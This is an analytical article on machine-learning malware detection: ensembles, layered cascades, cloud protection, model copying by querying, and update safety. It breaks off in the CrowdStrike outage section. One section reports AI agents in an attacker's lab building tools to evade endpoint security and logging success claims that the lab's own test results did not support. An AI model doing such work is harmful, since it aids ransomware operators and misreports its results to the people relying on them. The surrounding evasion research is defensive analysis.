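The researchers recommend the majority rule. It detected 76.4% of the malware altered to fool MalConv, while MalConv alone detected 39.8%. But the fuzzy hash made no errors on unaltered files because its database contained those same files. Without its vote, the two models would have detected 94.4% of the malware at a false positive rate of 39.6% if either could raise the alarm, or 54.1% at 0.99% if both had to agree. The majority rule's good result is therefore due mostly to the overlap between the hash database and the test files. The benign sample is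 also so small that 0.99% is a single file.

Salman and colleagues argue that an attacker who tries to fool several detectors at once must change the file so much that the changes become detectable. They trained a tree-based model to tell altered files from originals. It caught 99.8% of the files altered to fool MalConv, with 0.5% false alarms. The files altered to fool the fuzzy hash had changed much more, yet the model caught only 71% of them, with 30% false alarms. It did detect the 20 most heavily changed of these, but the kind of alteration seems to have mattered more than the amount.

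Nobody in this study attacked the combination itself. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reports such attacks on three combined defenses of neural networks outside malware detection, and an attacker who adapted to the combination beat all three with small changes. That result does not carry over directly to a product that also uses hand-written rules, which work very differently from a network, but it is a good reason to distrust a test in which the attacker targets only one part.

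### Training a model on the other models' scores

A vote treats a reliable detector and a poor one alike. Parikh, Stewart and Treit (2018), in *Protecting the Protector*, describe how Microsoft used stacking to avoid this in Windows Defender. The stacked model may take yes-or-no verdicts as its inputs, which they call Boolean stacking, or the other models' probabilities. With probabilities, a logistic version calculates

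p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the individual models, the w's are weights learned in training, and p is the final probability that the file is malicious.

One example comes from a small attack in central and western Canada that reached most of its targets within five and a half hours. Three models scored the file at 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, all close to "clean". A fourth, which used attributes defined by Microsoft's researchers, scored it at 0.99. The average is 0.30, and a majority vote would have let the file through. One stacked model scored it at 0.91 and classified it as malware. In another case, three individual models scored a malicious script at 0.06, 0.52 and 0.64, and the same stacked model also scored it at 0.91. A rule that blocks on any individual score above 0.9 would have missed the script.

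The weights can also leave a stacked model hardly more robust than its most heavily weighted member. Suppose the stacked model has a constant of −4, a weight of 6 on the fourth model and weights of 1 on the others. The Canadian file then gets z = 2.15 and a probability of 0.90. An attacker who lowers only the fourth model's score, from 0.99 to 0.10, reduces z to −3.19 and the probability to 0.04.

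Microsoft's answer is to make the members differ. Parikh and colleagues list four ways to do this:

- Give the models different features.
- Use different training algorithms.
- Train on different collections of files.
- Choose different optimization settings.

Their table of models includes decision trees on more than 10,000 properties of PE files, a linear model on more than 16 million static, behavioral and contextual features, and separate neural networks for emulation and for sandbox runs. Monotonic models were added later. Holly Stewart of Microsoft says in a Microsoft customer story that diversity "is really key to having a tamper-resilient machine learning system".

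Diverse models helped Microsoft against at least one real attack, which targeted the training data. Attackers sent Defender's servers fake traffic to build up a good reputation for a digital certificate. They had guessed that the time, the amount of traffic and the certificate were important features. Microsoft added models that used other features, and these models recognized the fake traffic and kept it out of the training data.

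The published robustness tests are less convincing. Parikh and colleagues added as many as ten classifiers that gave random scores. Detection fell only from 96.18% to 95.85%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. They also report that the stacked model withstood the compromise of any single member at a 1% false positive rate. Random scores are a mild test because the stacked model can learn to ignore them during training. An attacker would pick the members that matter most and push all their scores in the same direction.

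Stacking can also leak information about the correct labels into training. For example, if a member model was trained on a file, its score for that file is unrealistically good, and the stacked model learns to give that member's scores too much weight. When Microsoft removed the leaks it knew of, the measured detection rate on about 8.8 million files fell from 92.2% to a more realistic 82.0%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.26% to 0.37%.

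Many members also give no score for a given file, since a model for PDF documents can't score a script. In one case on the slides, the two models shown with a score rated a file clean, at 0.01 and 0.07, but the stacked model rated it 0.92. Parikh and colleagues suggest adding inputs that record which scores are missing, so that training can allow for the gaps.

Stacked models accounted for 12% of the blocks by Microsoft Defender's cloud service, and its other cloud protections accounted for the remaining 88%. A single model can safely block a file if its threshold is strict enough. For example, one of Microsoft's linear models wrongly flagged only 0.0001% of benign files when it required a probability above 0.90. Microsoft's Defender documentation still describes stacked classifiers that combine the models' results before a file runs.

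### Passing on only the doubtful files

Some checks are too slow to run on every file. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes sending a file to a deeper inspection if the previous one finds nothing. The cloud models usually returned a result within seconds, and the rare inconclusive cases took minutes. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a slow check in which a group of language models examines a file's code, and estimates that about 0.1% of daily traffic would need it. If the check takes five seconds for each of those files, it adds an average of only five milliseconds per file across all traffic.

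A sequence that stops only for alarms gives the same verdicts as the any-alarm rule. It saves time on malware but none on benign files, which have to pass every check. To save time on benign files, an early layer needs the power to clear them. If it flags a share a of the malware, wrongly clears a share c, and the last layer detects a share d of what remains, the sequence detects

a + (1 − a − c) × d

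Suppose the early layer flags 60% of the malware and clears 10%, and the last layer detects half of the rest. Together they detect 75%. If the early layer could not clear files and the last layer still detected half of what it received, they would detect 80%. An attacker therefore gains most by raising the share of malware that the early layer clears.

*Don't Trust Us* (2026) uses two thresholds in this way for Android apps and runs the apps that score between them. Its static model did better on every measure with two thresholds than with one, but the comparison left out the deferred apps, which were the hard ones and which the last layer still has to classify.

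### The three layers of OBELISK

The most detailed public test of a whole sequence of layers is OBELISK, which Ponte and colleagues modeled on what vendors disclose about their products. OBELISK first checks a file against the 236 YARA signatures and the allowlist of 2,648 Windows files described in the previous section, and a match on either ends the analysis.

If nothing matches, 1,000 boosted trees score the file on EMBER's features. Files with inconclusive scores go to Speakeasy, an emulator that records what the program does. Nebula, a neural network of the same general type as a language model, reads up to 512 pieces of that record and gives the final verdict.

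A single number, δ, sets both of the trees' thresholds. If p is the probability of malware according to the trees, the rules are:

- At p ≤ δ, the analysis ends and the file counts as benign.
- At p ≥ 1 − δ, the analysis ends and the file counts as malicious.
- In between, the file goes to the emulator.

At the highest δ tested, 0.03728, a file that scores 0.03 counts as benign, one that scores 0.97 counts as malicious, and one that scores 0.50 goes to the emulator. At the lowest δ, 0.0001, all three go to the emulator, because the trees decide only when the score is below 0.0001 or above 0.9999.

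The same idea can reduce the amount of training. If the signatures determine the verdict on a file, the trees may not need to train on it, and if the trees classify a file with high confidence, the behavior model may not need to train on it either. Ponte and colleagues built four versions to test this.

| Version | Trees learn from | Behavior model learns from | Thresholds on the trees |
|---|---|---|---|
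| Standard | All 100,212 training files | All 67,611 emulator reports | One |
| Version 1 | All training files | All reports | Two |
| Version 2 | The 79,319 files that no signature or allowlist entry settles | All reports | Two |
| Version 3 | The same 79,319 files | Only reports on files the trees doubt | Two |

In the standard version, the trees can block a file but never clear one, so everything they don't block goes to the emulator. The other three versions each have twelve variants, one per value of δ, which makes 37 systems in all. The behavior model in version 3 was trained on 59,461 reports at the lowest δ and 3,373 at the highest.

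### Speed when nobody is attacking

The researchers set every system to a false positive rate of about 1% and tested it on files from seven types of malware and on benign software. Version 3 at the highest δ was the fastest to train and detected about 96% of the malware. The emulator needs about 8.1 seconds per file, so generating 67,611 reports takes roughly 150 hours of computing, while generating 3,373 takes under eight. Fitting the models takes little time in comparison.

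The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. It sent most benign files to the emulator, and the behavior model made about 47% of its correct decisions. In the versions with two thresholds, the trees alone settled about 80% of the test files.

The average delay may be longer than four seconds on a real endpoint. About half of the test files were benign, a much smaller share than on a working computer. Unless an allowlist cleared benign programs first, the standard version would emulate almost every new program, and the average delay would approach eight seconds.

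Emulation can be faster than this and can run before other layers. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a tree model on the endpoint that scored the sequence of instructions a file executed under emulation. The model caught a new wave of Emotet malware in February 2018.

Sending more files to the emulator lowered the detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. OBELISK's behavior model is less accurate than its trees, so using it in place of the trees tends to make the result worse. Without an attacker, a fast sequence reduces detection very little.

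### Four levels of attacker knowledge

To measure how much the speed weakens detection under attack, Ponte and colleagues took 700 malicious files, 100 of each type, and altered them by content injection, either adding sections from benign programs or appending up to 1.5 kilobytes of data. They tested four levels of attacker knowledge.

| Level | What the attacker knows | How the attacker prepares the files |
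|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the product | Fools a public tree model |
| 2 | The signatures | Fools the public model and avoids content that sets off the signatures |
| 3 | The product's trees | Fools those trees but ignores the signatures |
| 4 | The signatures and the trees | Fools both |

The attacker does not know the product's thresholds at any level. At levels 3 and 4, the attacker assumes the threshold that would give 1% false positives on a different collection of files. A malicious file counts as evading a system if any one of its altered versions gets through, which is a suitably strict standard.

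Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew more. The standard version was the most robust at almost every level and tied with other systems at level 3. Versions 1 and 2 came next, and version 3 was the easiest to evade. Training on less data therefore made the system more vulnerable to attack, even where it had barely changed detection of ordinary malware.

The attacks also slowed the systems down. Added content takes longer to measure, and malware that gets past the signatures and trees triggers the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could deliberately overload the slowest layer this way.

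For versions 1 and 2, robustness was best at middle values of δ, 0.00316 and 0.00518. At high values, attackers could evade detection by fooling the trees alone. Very low values probably do harm because δ sets both thresholds, so a low δ also stops the trees from blocking any file that scores below 0.9999 and leaves the decision to the weaker behavior model. A vendor could avoid this by setting the two thresholds separately, for example with a very low limit for clearing files and a more ordinary one for blocking them.

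### Which layer stopped the attacks

In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks at levels 1 and 3, where the attacker ignored them, and about 25% at levels 2 and 4. The difference came from accidental matches on injected content, which an attacker who has the rules can avoid. The 25% is close to the share of unaltered malware that these signatures catch, so most of those files probably have original code that matches a rule. For signatures that a vendor installs on customers' machines, 25% is the safer figure to plan with.

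The behavior model helped only when it was trained on all the reports. In version 3 at the highest δ, it stopped almost none of the attacks that had got past the other two layers, even though the added content doesn't run.

The training data probably explains this. The filter had removed the malware that the trees detected easily, so the behavior model was trained on the 3,373 unusual cases that remained. But attackers start with malware that the trees detect and alter the file until the trees miss it. In the emulator, the altered file still behaves like ordinary malware, which was the kind least represented in the behavior model's training data. A vendor that filters its training data this way removes the examples most useful to its last layer.

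### What the tests left out

Ponte and colleagues altered files to fool the first layers, or stand-ins for them, and then tested those files on the whole sequence. Attacking the complete system directly would have meant waiting for the emulator after every change. With 500 tries per file at about eight seconds each, one kind of attack on 700 files would take about 32 days for each of the 37 systems. A criminal disguising a single program would need little more than an hour, if the product allowed that many tries.

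They also did not design any attack to fool the behavior model. They rightly treat their robustness figures as upper limits, but their argument that a stronger attacker would only strengthen their comparison between the systems is doubtful. Part of the standard version's lead comes from the behavior model, so an attacker who could fool that model might shrink the lead considerably.

The tests exclude every file that the emulator couldn't process, and in the SLIFER tests the same emulator failed on nearly half of the 2022 files. The tests also don't measure the effects of packing and drift separately. The training malware dates from January 2022 and the test malware from April 2022, only three months later.

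### Choosing a version

Ponte and colleagues end with four recommendations, each for a different set of constraints.

| Situation | Recommended version | What the vendor gets |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint outweighs the others | Version 3, δ = 0.00316 | Reasonable results on every measure, the best on none |
| Little computing power for training or for use | Version 3, δ = 0.03728 | Fast training and verdicts, about 96% detection, weak resistance to attack |
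| Plenty of computing power for training, little for use | Version 1, δ = 0.00316 | Fast verdicts and robustness close to the standard version |
| Detection and robustness matter most, and a delay of seconds is acceptable | Standard | The most robust system and the slowest |

The third situation is closest to that of an endpoint vendor, which can train for weeks on its own machines but has to answer quickly on the customer's. Version 1 keeps the full training data for both models and clears a file early only if the trees' estimated probability of malware is about 0.3% or less. At the same δ, the standard version detected on average less than 10 percentage points more of the altered malware than version 3, and version 1 should fall between the two. For most customers, that loss of detection is probably better than waiting several seconds for every new program.

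## Keeping part of the detector in the cloud

Slow checks can run on the vendor's servers instead of the customer's machine. In cloud-delivered protection, the endpoint checks files with small local models and queries the vendor's servers about the doubtful ones. The servers can run models much too large for a laptop. Attackers also can't get a copy of those models to study, the way Skylight studied Cylance's.

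### One unknown file, step by step

Microsoft's documentation for Defender, in copies from 2025 and 2026, describes what happens when someone downloads and double-clicks a program that no antivirus company has seen before.

Defender first checks the file on the machine with small learned models, heuristics and an analysis of the file's behavior. Microsoft doesn't say how long this step takes, but a static model usually needs only a fraction of a second.

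If the result is unclear, the endpoint sends the servers a short description of the file. According to Microsoft, the description can include the file's size, several kinds of hash, the signer, the address the file came from, the program that started it, and any changes it has made to the system. Models on the servers often reach a verdict within milliseconds. The check can be synchronous, meaning the file stays closed until the verdict arrives, or asynchronous, meaning it opens while the servers are still working.

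If the description isn't enough, the servers request the file itself. Defender locks the file, uploads a copy and waits. The lock lasts 10 seconds by default, according to Microsoft, and an administrator can add up to 50 more. If no verdict arrives in that time, the file runs. The US Defense Department's rules for configuring Defender require the full 50 extra seconds, as Tenable's *Microsoft Defender AV must enable extended cloud check* shows. Meanwhile the user sees a notice about a scan, which "usually doesn't take very long", in the words of Microsoft's *What is a cloud security scan?*

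Once the servers have the copy, larger models can examine its full contents. The servers can also run it in a sandbox, which antivirus engineers call detonation.

| Step | What the servers receive | Time | What happens to the file meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local check | Nothing | A fraction of a second | It waits |
| Description | Hashes, size, signer, origin, behavior | Often milliseconds | It waits, or opens if the check is asynchronous |
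| Upload | A copy of the file | Seconds | Defender locks it for 10 to 60 seconds |
| Detonation | The same copy | Minutes, in Microsoft's 2017 example | It runs if the lock has ended without a verdict |

The lock is part of a feature called block at first sight, which covers only files from the internet, according to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*. The endpoint may still send a description of a program that arrives on a USB stick, but this feature will not lock the program.

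Microsoft (2017) already described the same design, in which the endpoint sends a description of the file first and a copy only in rarer cases.

### Emotet, February 2018

Microsoft has published two detailed cases. Both are the vendor's own accounts, and both are now more than eight years old.

At 12:46 a.m. on 3 February 2018, a Windows 7 user in North Carolina became the first target of a new wave of Emotet malware. The endpoint's emulation model, a set of 20 decision trees, gave the file a high probability of being malicious. The endpoint then sent cloud servers a description of the file, including its emulated behavior, fuzzy hashes, entropy and any signs of packing.

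About 30 models, some using millions of features, ran in parallel on the servers, and at least nine classified the file as malware. Microsoft says that the servers combine these results with reputation data and allowlist rules and reply in a fraction of a second. In this case, they instructed the endpoint to block the file. Less than a minute after the first encounter, the servers had a copy of the file, and neural networks identified it as Emotet from its contents and its behavior in the sandbox.

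Over the next 30 minutes, the attackers tried to reach more than a thousand potential victims, and Microsoft says Defender protected all of them. The case is good evidence that the servers respond quickly, but weaker evidence that they were needed, because the local model had already rated the file as probably malicious.

### Bad Rabbit, October 2017

The other case went less well. At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a Defender user in St. Petersburg downloaded Bad Rabbit, newly released ransomware disguised as a Flash update.

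Defender flagged the file as suspicious and sent a description to the servers. Several models there also rated it suspicious, but none with enough confidence to block it. Defender then locked the file and uploaded a copy, and within a few seconds a neural network gave it an 81.6% probability of being malware. To limit false alarms, the servers required at least 90% to block a file, so Defender let the ransomware run.

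Eight more people in Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Bulgaria became victims while the servers ran the file in a sandbox. A second network, which used both the file's contents and its recorded behavior, then gave it a score of 90.7%. When a tenth user, in Ukraine, downloaded the file at 11:31, 14 minutes after the first, the servers blocked it. After that, they could recognize the file by its hash alone.

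Microsoft points out that customers who accept more false alarms can choose a lower threshold, under which the first score of 81.6% could have been enough to protect the first victim. It does not say how many more benign files such a setting would block. A longer lock would have helped only if the sandbox result was ready within a minute, and Microsoft does not say when it was ready. If the second network had scored the file one point lower, the servers would have kept letting it through.

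Later customers are protected quickly only if they receive the same file. If an attacker varies the file for each victim, the servers have to classify each version instead of looking up an earlier result.

### Why attackers want to rehearse

Microsoft's security argument for keeping models on servers begins with how attackers prepare. They test a new version of their malware offline against antivirus products, adjust it until nothing detects it, and only then start the attack. Microsoft adds that criminals can buy help with this from specialists.

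A small calculation shows what a rehearsal is worth. Suppose that 2% of the versions an attacker could make would get past a detector. An attacker who releases one version without testing it has a 2% chance of success. If versions succeed or fail independently, an attacker who can test 100 of them in private finds at least one that works with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

and can then send that version to every target.

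Attackers can't privately test their files against a model on the vendor's servers. They must either attack without testing against it or send trial versions to the vendor, which can watch them and respond before the attack begins. Parikh and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because models on the endpoint still work without a connection, but attackers can test against them unnoticed for as long as they like.

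The argument depends on four conditions. Attackers must rely on rehearsal, and they must have no good way to rehearse without the vendor's servers. The vendor must recognize their trial queries among its ordinary traffic and act on them before the attack reaches its customers. The evidence for the first condition is strong, but each of the others has exceptions.

### Rehearsing without the server

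An attacker who can't get the vendor's model can practice on a substitute, which works best if it resembles the target. The software on the endpoint helps them build one, because it contains the code that extracts features from each file.

Kaspersky's researchers tested this on one of their own products and described the experiment on the company's site Securelist. The endpoint extracts the features and sends them to the company's servers, where the model runs. The researchers had no access to the model's internals, but knowing the features was enough to attack it. According to AVID's *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, most of the altered malware evaded detection. Moving only the model to a server therefore provides limited protection if attackers can still work out which features it uses.

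Microsoft's server-side models also use each file's reputation, which a substitute model trained only on file contents can't reproduce. The OBELISK tests suggest that hiding some layers helps a vendor even if it can't hide them all.

### Copying a detector by querying it

Attackers can also train a substitute on a product's verdicts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, did this with 11 antivirus products, ten of them commercial, using about 241,000 malicious and benign files. They saw only whether a product flagged a file. They recorded the verdicts on the original files and also submitted changed versions of the malicious ones to find out which parts a product reacted to. The substitutes agreed with the products on 97.43% of the test files on average.

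For comparison, the products gave the correct verdict on 91.46% of the files on average, so a perfect detector that had learned nothing from them would have agreed with them just as often. Copies made by an older method, which learned only from verdicts on whole files, agreed about 94.6% of the time. The new copies were still close enough to be useful to an attacker, and the researchers used them to alter malware so that the products missed most of it.

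The researchers also compared their copies with later versions of seven of the products. After seven months, agreement had fallen by only 1.59%. But they used the same test files, and a vendor's updates mostly concern new malware. The small drop shows that the products rarely changed their verdicts on old files, which is weaker evidence that a copy stays accurate on new ones.

Yang and colleagues probably got most of their verdicts from software on their own computer. They needed about 67 queries for each of about 120,000 malicious files, or roughly 8 million queries per product. Each query took about 0.03 seconds, they met no limits on the number of queries, and they used offline scanners for two of the products. If so, the study mainly confirms that attackers can copy whatever a vendor installs on the endpoint. To copy a model on a server in the same way, attackers would have to send the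 vendor millions of related files, and the vendor could limit or block the account that sent them.

### Whether the vendor notices

A vendor receives every query to its servers, but it still has to tell an attacker's queries from the rest. In 2018 Microsoft's service handled about 2.3 billion queries a day. If an attacker needs 500 attempts to find a version that evades detection, those attempts make up about one in five million of a single day's queries.

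The obvious sign of an attacker probing the detector is a series of similar files, each slightly different from the last. A defense that judges every query separately will miss this pattern. *MalProtect* (2023) describes the first "stateful" defense for malware detection, which judges queries in light of earlier ones. The defense also offers some protection against malware that attackers prepared on a substitute model. A vendor using such a defense would have to link an attacker's queries, which may come from many machines and accounts, and distinguish them from those of customers, such as software developers, who legitimately produce many similar files.

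Large-scale manipulation is easier to notice in the cloud. When attackers sent fake certificate traffic to Microsoft, the first sign was a rise in the share of traffic that the models could not classify. The same case shows a drawback of the cloud, since a service that learns from its customers' traffic gives attackers a way to influence it.

Vendors have sometimes learned much more than the fact that an attacker was testing their product. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas et al., 2025) describes how Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an extortion attempt. The attacker had installed an old version of the company's endpoint software on virtual machines to test a tool for disabling such products. Because those machines were connected to the client's security platform, the investigators could access them. They found the tool, videos demonstrating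 it, and documents that helped them identify one of the people involved. The attempt to bypass the product failed.

Cases like this show that visibility can be very valuable, but not how often a vendor has it, because attackers who rehearse unnoticed don't appear in the vendor's reports.

### An attacker's laboratory with AI agents

In May 2026, the security company Sophos found a more elaborate laboratory. An attacker had set up virtual machines with different endpoint products, including those of Sophos and CrowdStrike, and one machine with none for comparison. About a dozen AI agents, programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks, helped write and test tools meant to evade the products. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others. People reviewed the results and decided what to change. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*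 describes the work as a structured engineering cycle in which AI mainly coordinated tasks and supported experiments.

The agents produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 techniques. Their notes recorded many failures at first and almost universal success after several rounds. Sophos found that the documented test results did not necessarily support the claimed success, and could not explain the difference. An attacker who trusts such notes may attack with tools that don't work. The work took days, where a person would have needed weeks. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) considers this speed more important than the techniques, which were not new.

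*AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a separate, more modest result from 2025. The security company Outflank spent three months training an open-source language model to produce malware that got past Defender about 8% of the time.

The Sophos case is strong evidence that attackers rehearse and partial evidence that vendors can see them do it. Sophos noticed the laboratory because one of the test machines was registered in a customer's account and set off alerts. An endpoint product that reports to its vendor is hard to test fully offline, and a connected test machine can expose its owner.

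Noticing the rehearsal did not stop the operator, who Sophos reports went on to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos does not say whether the victims included its own customers, or whether the tools from the laboratory got past any product during those attacks, so we can't tell from this case whether it reacted in time to protect its customers.

Faster rehearsal also leaves vendors less time to respond. If an attacker needs weeks to develop a tool, analysts can study the first attempts before the finished version appears, but if the work takes days, much of the response has to be automatic because an investigation by people usually takes longer. Microsoft said in 2018 that it updated most of its cloud models daily, which may be fast enough if the attacker's trial versions enter the training data correctly labeled.

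Cheap automated testing makes the models on the endpoint a weaker barrier, since an attacker can run them offline any number of times. This strengthens the case for keeping some of the detector on a server, but it also means a vendor should expect many more trial queries there. Sophos does not think its case is typical of what vendors get to see. Investigators could examine this laboratory because the attacker left it on a device within their reach, but in many other incidents the use of AI leaves no trace in the data a vendor collects.

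### Machines without a connection

The servers can protect only the machines that can reach them. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives scanned 10,000 malicious files with 20 consumer products in March 2026, first without an internet connection and then with one. The table shows the average result and the results for four of the products.

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online |
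|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 products | 91.2% | 96.8% |
| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% |

Microsoft's product missed about 1,080 files offline and 190 online, so the connection let it catch roughly four fifths of the files it missed offline. Five products, including Bitdefender and three that use its engine, detected the same share online and offline. Vendors can therefore choose whether to rely heavily on the cloud, and can do well in such a test without doing so.

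The offline column also indicates what an attacker can learn by testing malware privately against a disconnected copy of Defender, which gives only the weaker of its two results. The malware then faces the same conditions on other disconnected machines, but on a connected machine it faces checks that the attacker has not tested against.

The test has two limits. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting malware at the beginning of February, so the vendors had about a month to add these files to their servers. Part of the online advantage probably comes from looking up known malware, which is little evidence of how well the servers judge new files. The laboratory also ran the undetected files only on connected machines, where the products protected against 99.79% of the malware on average, so it didn't measure how much of the difference between online and offline detection behavior rules would make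 up on an offline machine.

AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms on benign software may also rise offline, because the product can't check the vendor's allowlist. A machine that is online may still be unable to reach the vendor's servers, for instance if a firewall blocks them. Some machines never connect, and AV-Comparatives runs a separate yearly certification for products that protect isolated industrial systems.

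### Customers who refuse uploads

Customers can also decide how much the servers receive. A law firm or a hospital may not want copies of its files on another company's computers. By default, Defender uploads file types that rarely contain personal data, such as programs, and asks the user before sending anything else. Administrators can make it ask every time or forbid all uploads.

Microsoft warns that forbidding uploads turns off block at first sight. The endpoint can still send descriptions of files, but the servers can no longer request a suspicious file and must classify it from its description alone. If the customer turns off cloud protection completely, only the local checks remain.

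By the time the tenth user downloaded Bad Rabbit, the servers needed only the file's hash, so a customer who refused uploads would have had the same protection as anyone else. That protection depends on copies that other people have sent. If an attacker makes a file for a single company, nobody else will have uploaded a copy, so a company that refuses uploads can't benefit in this way.

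## Shipping updates quickly and safely

Microsoft's servers blocked Bad Rabbit 14 minutes after the first victim downloaded it, without customers having to install anything. Most other fixes to a detector must be sent to millions of endpoints, and a faulty update spreads as quickly as a good one. Vendors therefore change some parts of a detector within minutes and others only after weeks of testing.

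### How fast each part can change

| Part | How fast it can change | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the vendor's servers | Daily at Microsoft | Give wrong verdicts to every connected customer |
| Threshold | At once on a server, with the next update on an endpoint | Cause false alarms if it is too low, or let malware through if it is too high |
| Rule or list entry on the endpoint | Several times a day | Block legitimate software or clear malware |
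| Model on the endpoint | With a new software version at CrowdStrike | Give wrong verdicts until the next version |
| Parser and other code | Monthly at Microsoft, after weeks of testing | Crash the machine, or feed the model values it never trained on |

How quickly an update can ship safely depends partly on where the changed component runs. Drivers run in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can stop the whole machine. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where a fault usually stops only that program. According to Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*, Defender's frequent detection updates change only user-mode components, while the monthly updates may also change drivers. Weber's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices* (August 2024) describes the same division.

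Vendors release endpoint models in different ways. CrowdStrike includes them only in full software releases. Arctic Wolf's *Aurora Endpoint Security safe deployment practices* groups "model updates" with frequently released detection content, although the company shipped its new local scoring model, PE8, in a new version of its Windows software. After the 2019 bypass, Cylance fixed its cloud scoring in three days, but Dell's customers waited two months for a new model.

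A model also has to match its parser, so a vendor that changes what the parser ignores has to retrain the model and ship both together.

Microsoft is making some of its slower updates more flexible. In May 2026 it began delivering updates for Defender's endpoint detection and response component separately from the monthly Windows updates. This component records activity so that analysts can investigate attacks. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft expected to finish the change by the fall.

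### From a new file to a new model

Vendors gather files and file descriptions from customers' machines and services such as VirusTotal. In an undated account that uses an older name for Defender, Microsoft says it trains its models daily on the latest data. One model may use about 100 million rows, each with 190,000 features.

Daily updates leave little time to find out which files are malicious. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues collected antivirus verdicts within a day of each file's arrival on VirusTotal and again at least 90 days later. They counted a file as benign only if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it arrived. A model trained on the first day's verdicts would have learned to treat the malware in their hardest test set as benign, because every product missed it at first.

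Vendors can have analysts label some files sooner. According to *Trident* (2026), the main remedy for drift is to have experts periodically label a selection of new files and retrain the model with those files included. The selection often favors files least like the existing training data, because an expert's time is most useful there.

**Checking against benign software.** Before release, the vendor runs the new model on a large collection of known benign files. The collection has to be very large. If the model raises no alarm on n files, the highest false positive rate p that is still reasonably likely, at 95% confidence, satisfies

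(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

A vendor needs to test about three million benign files without a single false alarm to show that a model wrongly flags fewer than one file in a million, as one of Microsoft's linear models did. The files also have to resemble what customers use, because a test on files taken only from Windows installations would give little evidence of how the model treats a dentist's booking program.

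**Silent trial.** The new model can then score files on customers' machines without blocking anything, while the vendor compares its verdicts with those of the old one. This tests the model on software missing from the vendor's collection. Microsoft and Arctic Wolf describe internal trials and monitoring in their release documents, but neither document mentions a silent trial.

**Staged release.** Microsoft sends updates through groups of machines called rings. The first ring for monthly updates consists of its own employees and millions of internal devices. Staff watch for crashes, slow performance and false positives before moving to the next ring. Arctic Wolf releases software updates one region at a time, starting with Southeast Asia and ending with Japan. WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR* describes the security company's four release channels: internal testing, staging, a small group of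 customers called "Friends & Family", and everyone else. A package that fails an automated test does not move to the next channel.

Customers can add their own delay. Microsoft suggests holding back new versions of Defender's scanning engine by two days on production machines. For detection updates, its recommended setting leaves about three hours to notice a false positive.

Microsoft says it can correct faulty detection updates through the cloud "in minutes". Arctic Wolf can suppress a faulty detection, publish a corrected version or stop a rollout. It lists centroids as a way to deliver detection content to machines without a connection. Cylance's product used centroids in 2019 to overrule its neural network on particular families of programs, and Arctic Wolf appears to have kept some form of them.

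Withdrawing a bad update stops further damage but doesn't always undo earlier damage. A machine may already have deleted a file it needed, or allowed malware that a corrected model would block.

Staging also delays protection. The Emotet attackers in February 2018 tried to reach more than a thousand targets in 30 minutes, so an endpoint update that took three hours would have arrived too late for all of them. The delay matters less for connected machines, which can check a new file with the cloud servers while the endpoint update is still moving through the rings, but offline machines don't get the new protection until the update reaches them.

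The machines that get an update first can also fail to represent the rest. If a new local model wrongly flagged an accounting program that only Japanese companies use, Arctic Wolf would see no problem in the first five regions. The staged rollout would still limit the damage to one region.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

The best-known failed security update was for CrowdStrike's endpoint software, the Falcon sensor. The faulty file contained detection content, not a learned model. In both of its reviews, CrowdStrike describes this content as a set of behavioral heuristics, separate from the sensor's AI.

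In 2024 CrowdStrike updated its sensor through "Sensor Content" and "Rapid Response Content". Sensor Content, which included the machine-learning models, came only with new sensor versions. The company tested each version on its own machines, then with early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content came from the cloud whenever the company needed it and went through none of those stages. The *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that Sensor Content is "not dynamically updated from the cloud", and the *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) also states that the company compiles the on-device models into each sensor release. Both documents are CrowdStrike's own descriptions of its product that summer, and later versions could work differently.

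The error began in February 2024, when a new sensor version added a way to detect misuse of named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. The new rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

Nobody noticed the missing value for nearly five months, because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look the value up. All 12 automated test cases used one, as did the stress test in March and the four rules CrowdStrike released between March and late April.

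On 19 July, the company released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks new content passed the rule because it was written for a sensor that supplies 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory past the end of the list. Because this code ran in the kernel, Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*. Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. A Microsoft executive later recalled that some customers had to send staff to oil rigs by helicopter. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online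 by 29 July, ten days after the release.

The company's repairs addressed the bug at several points:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
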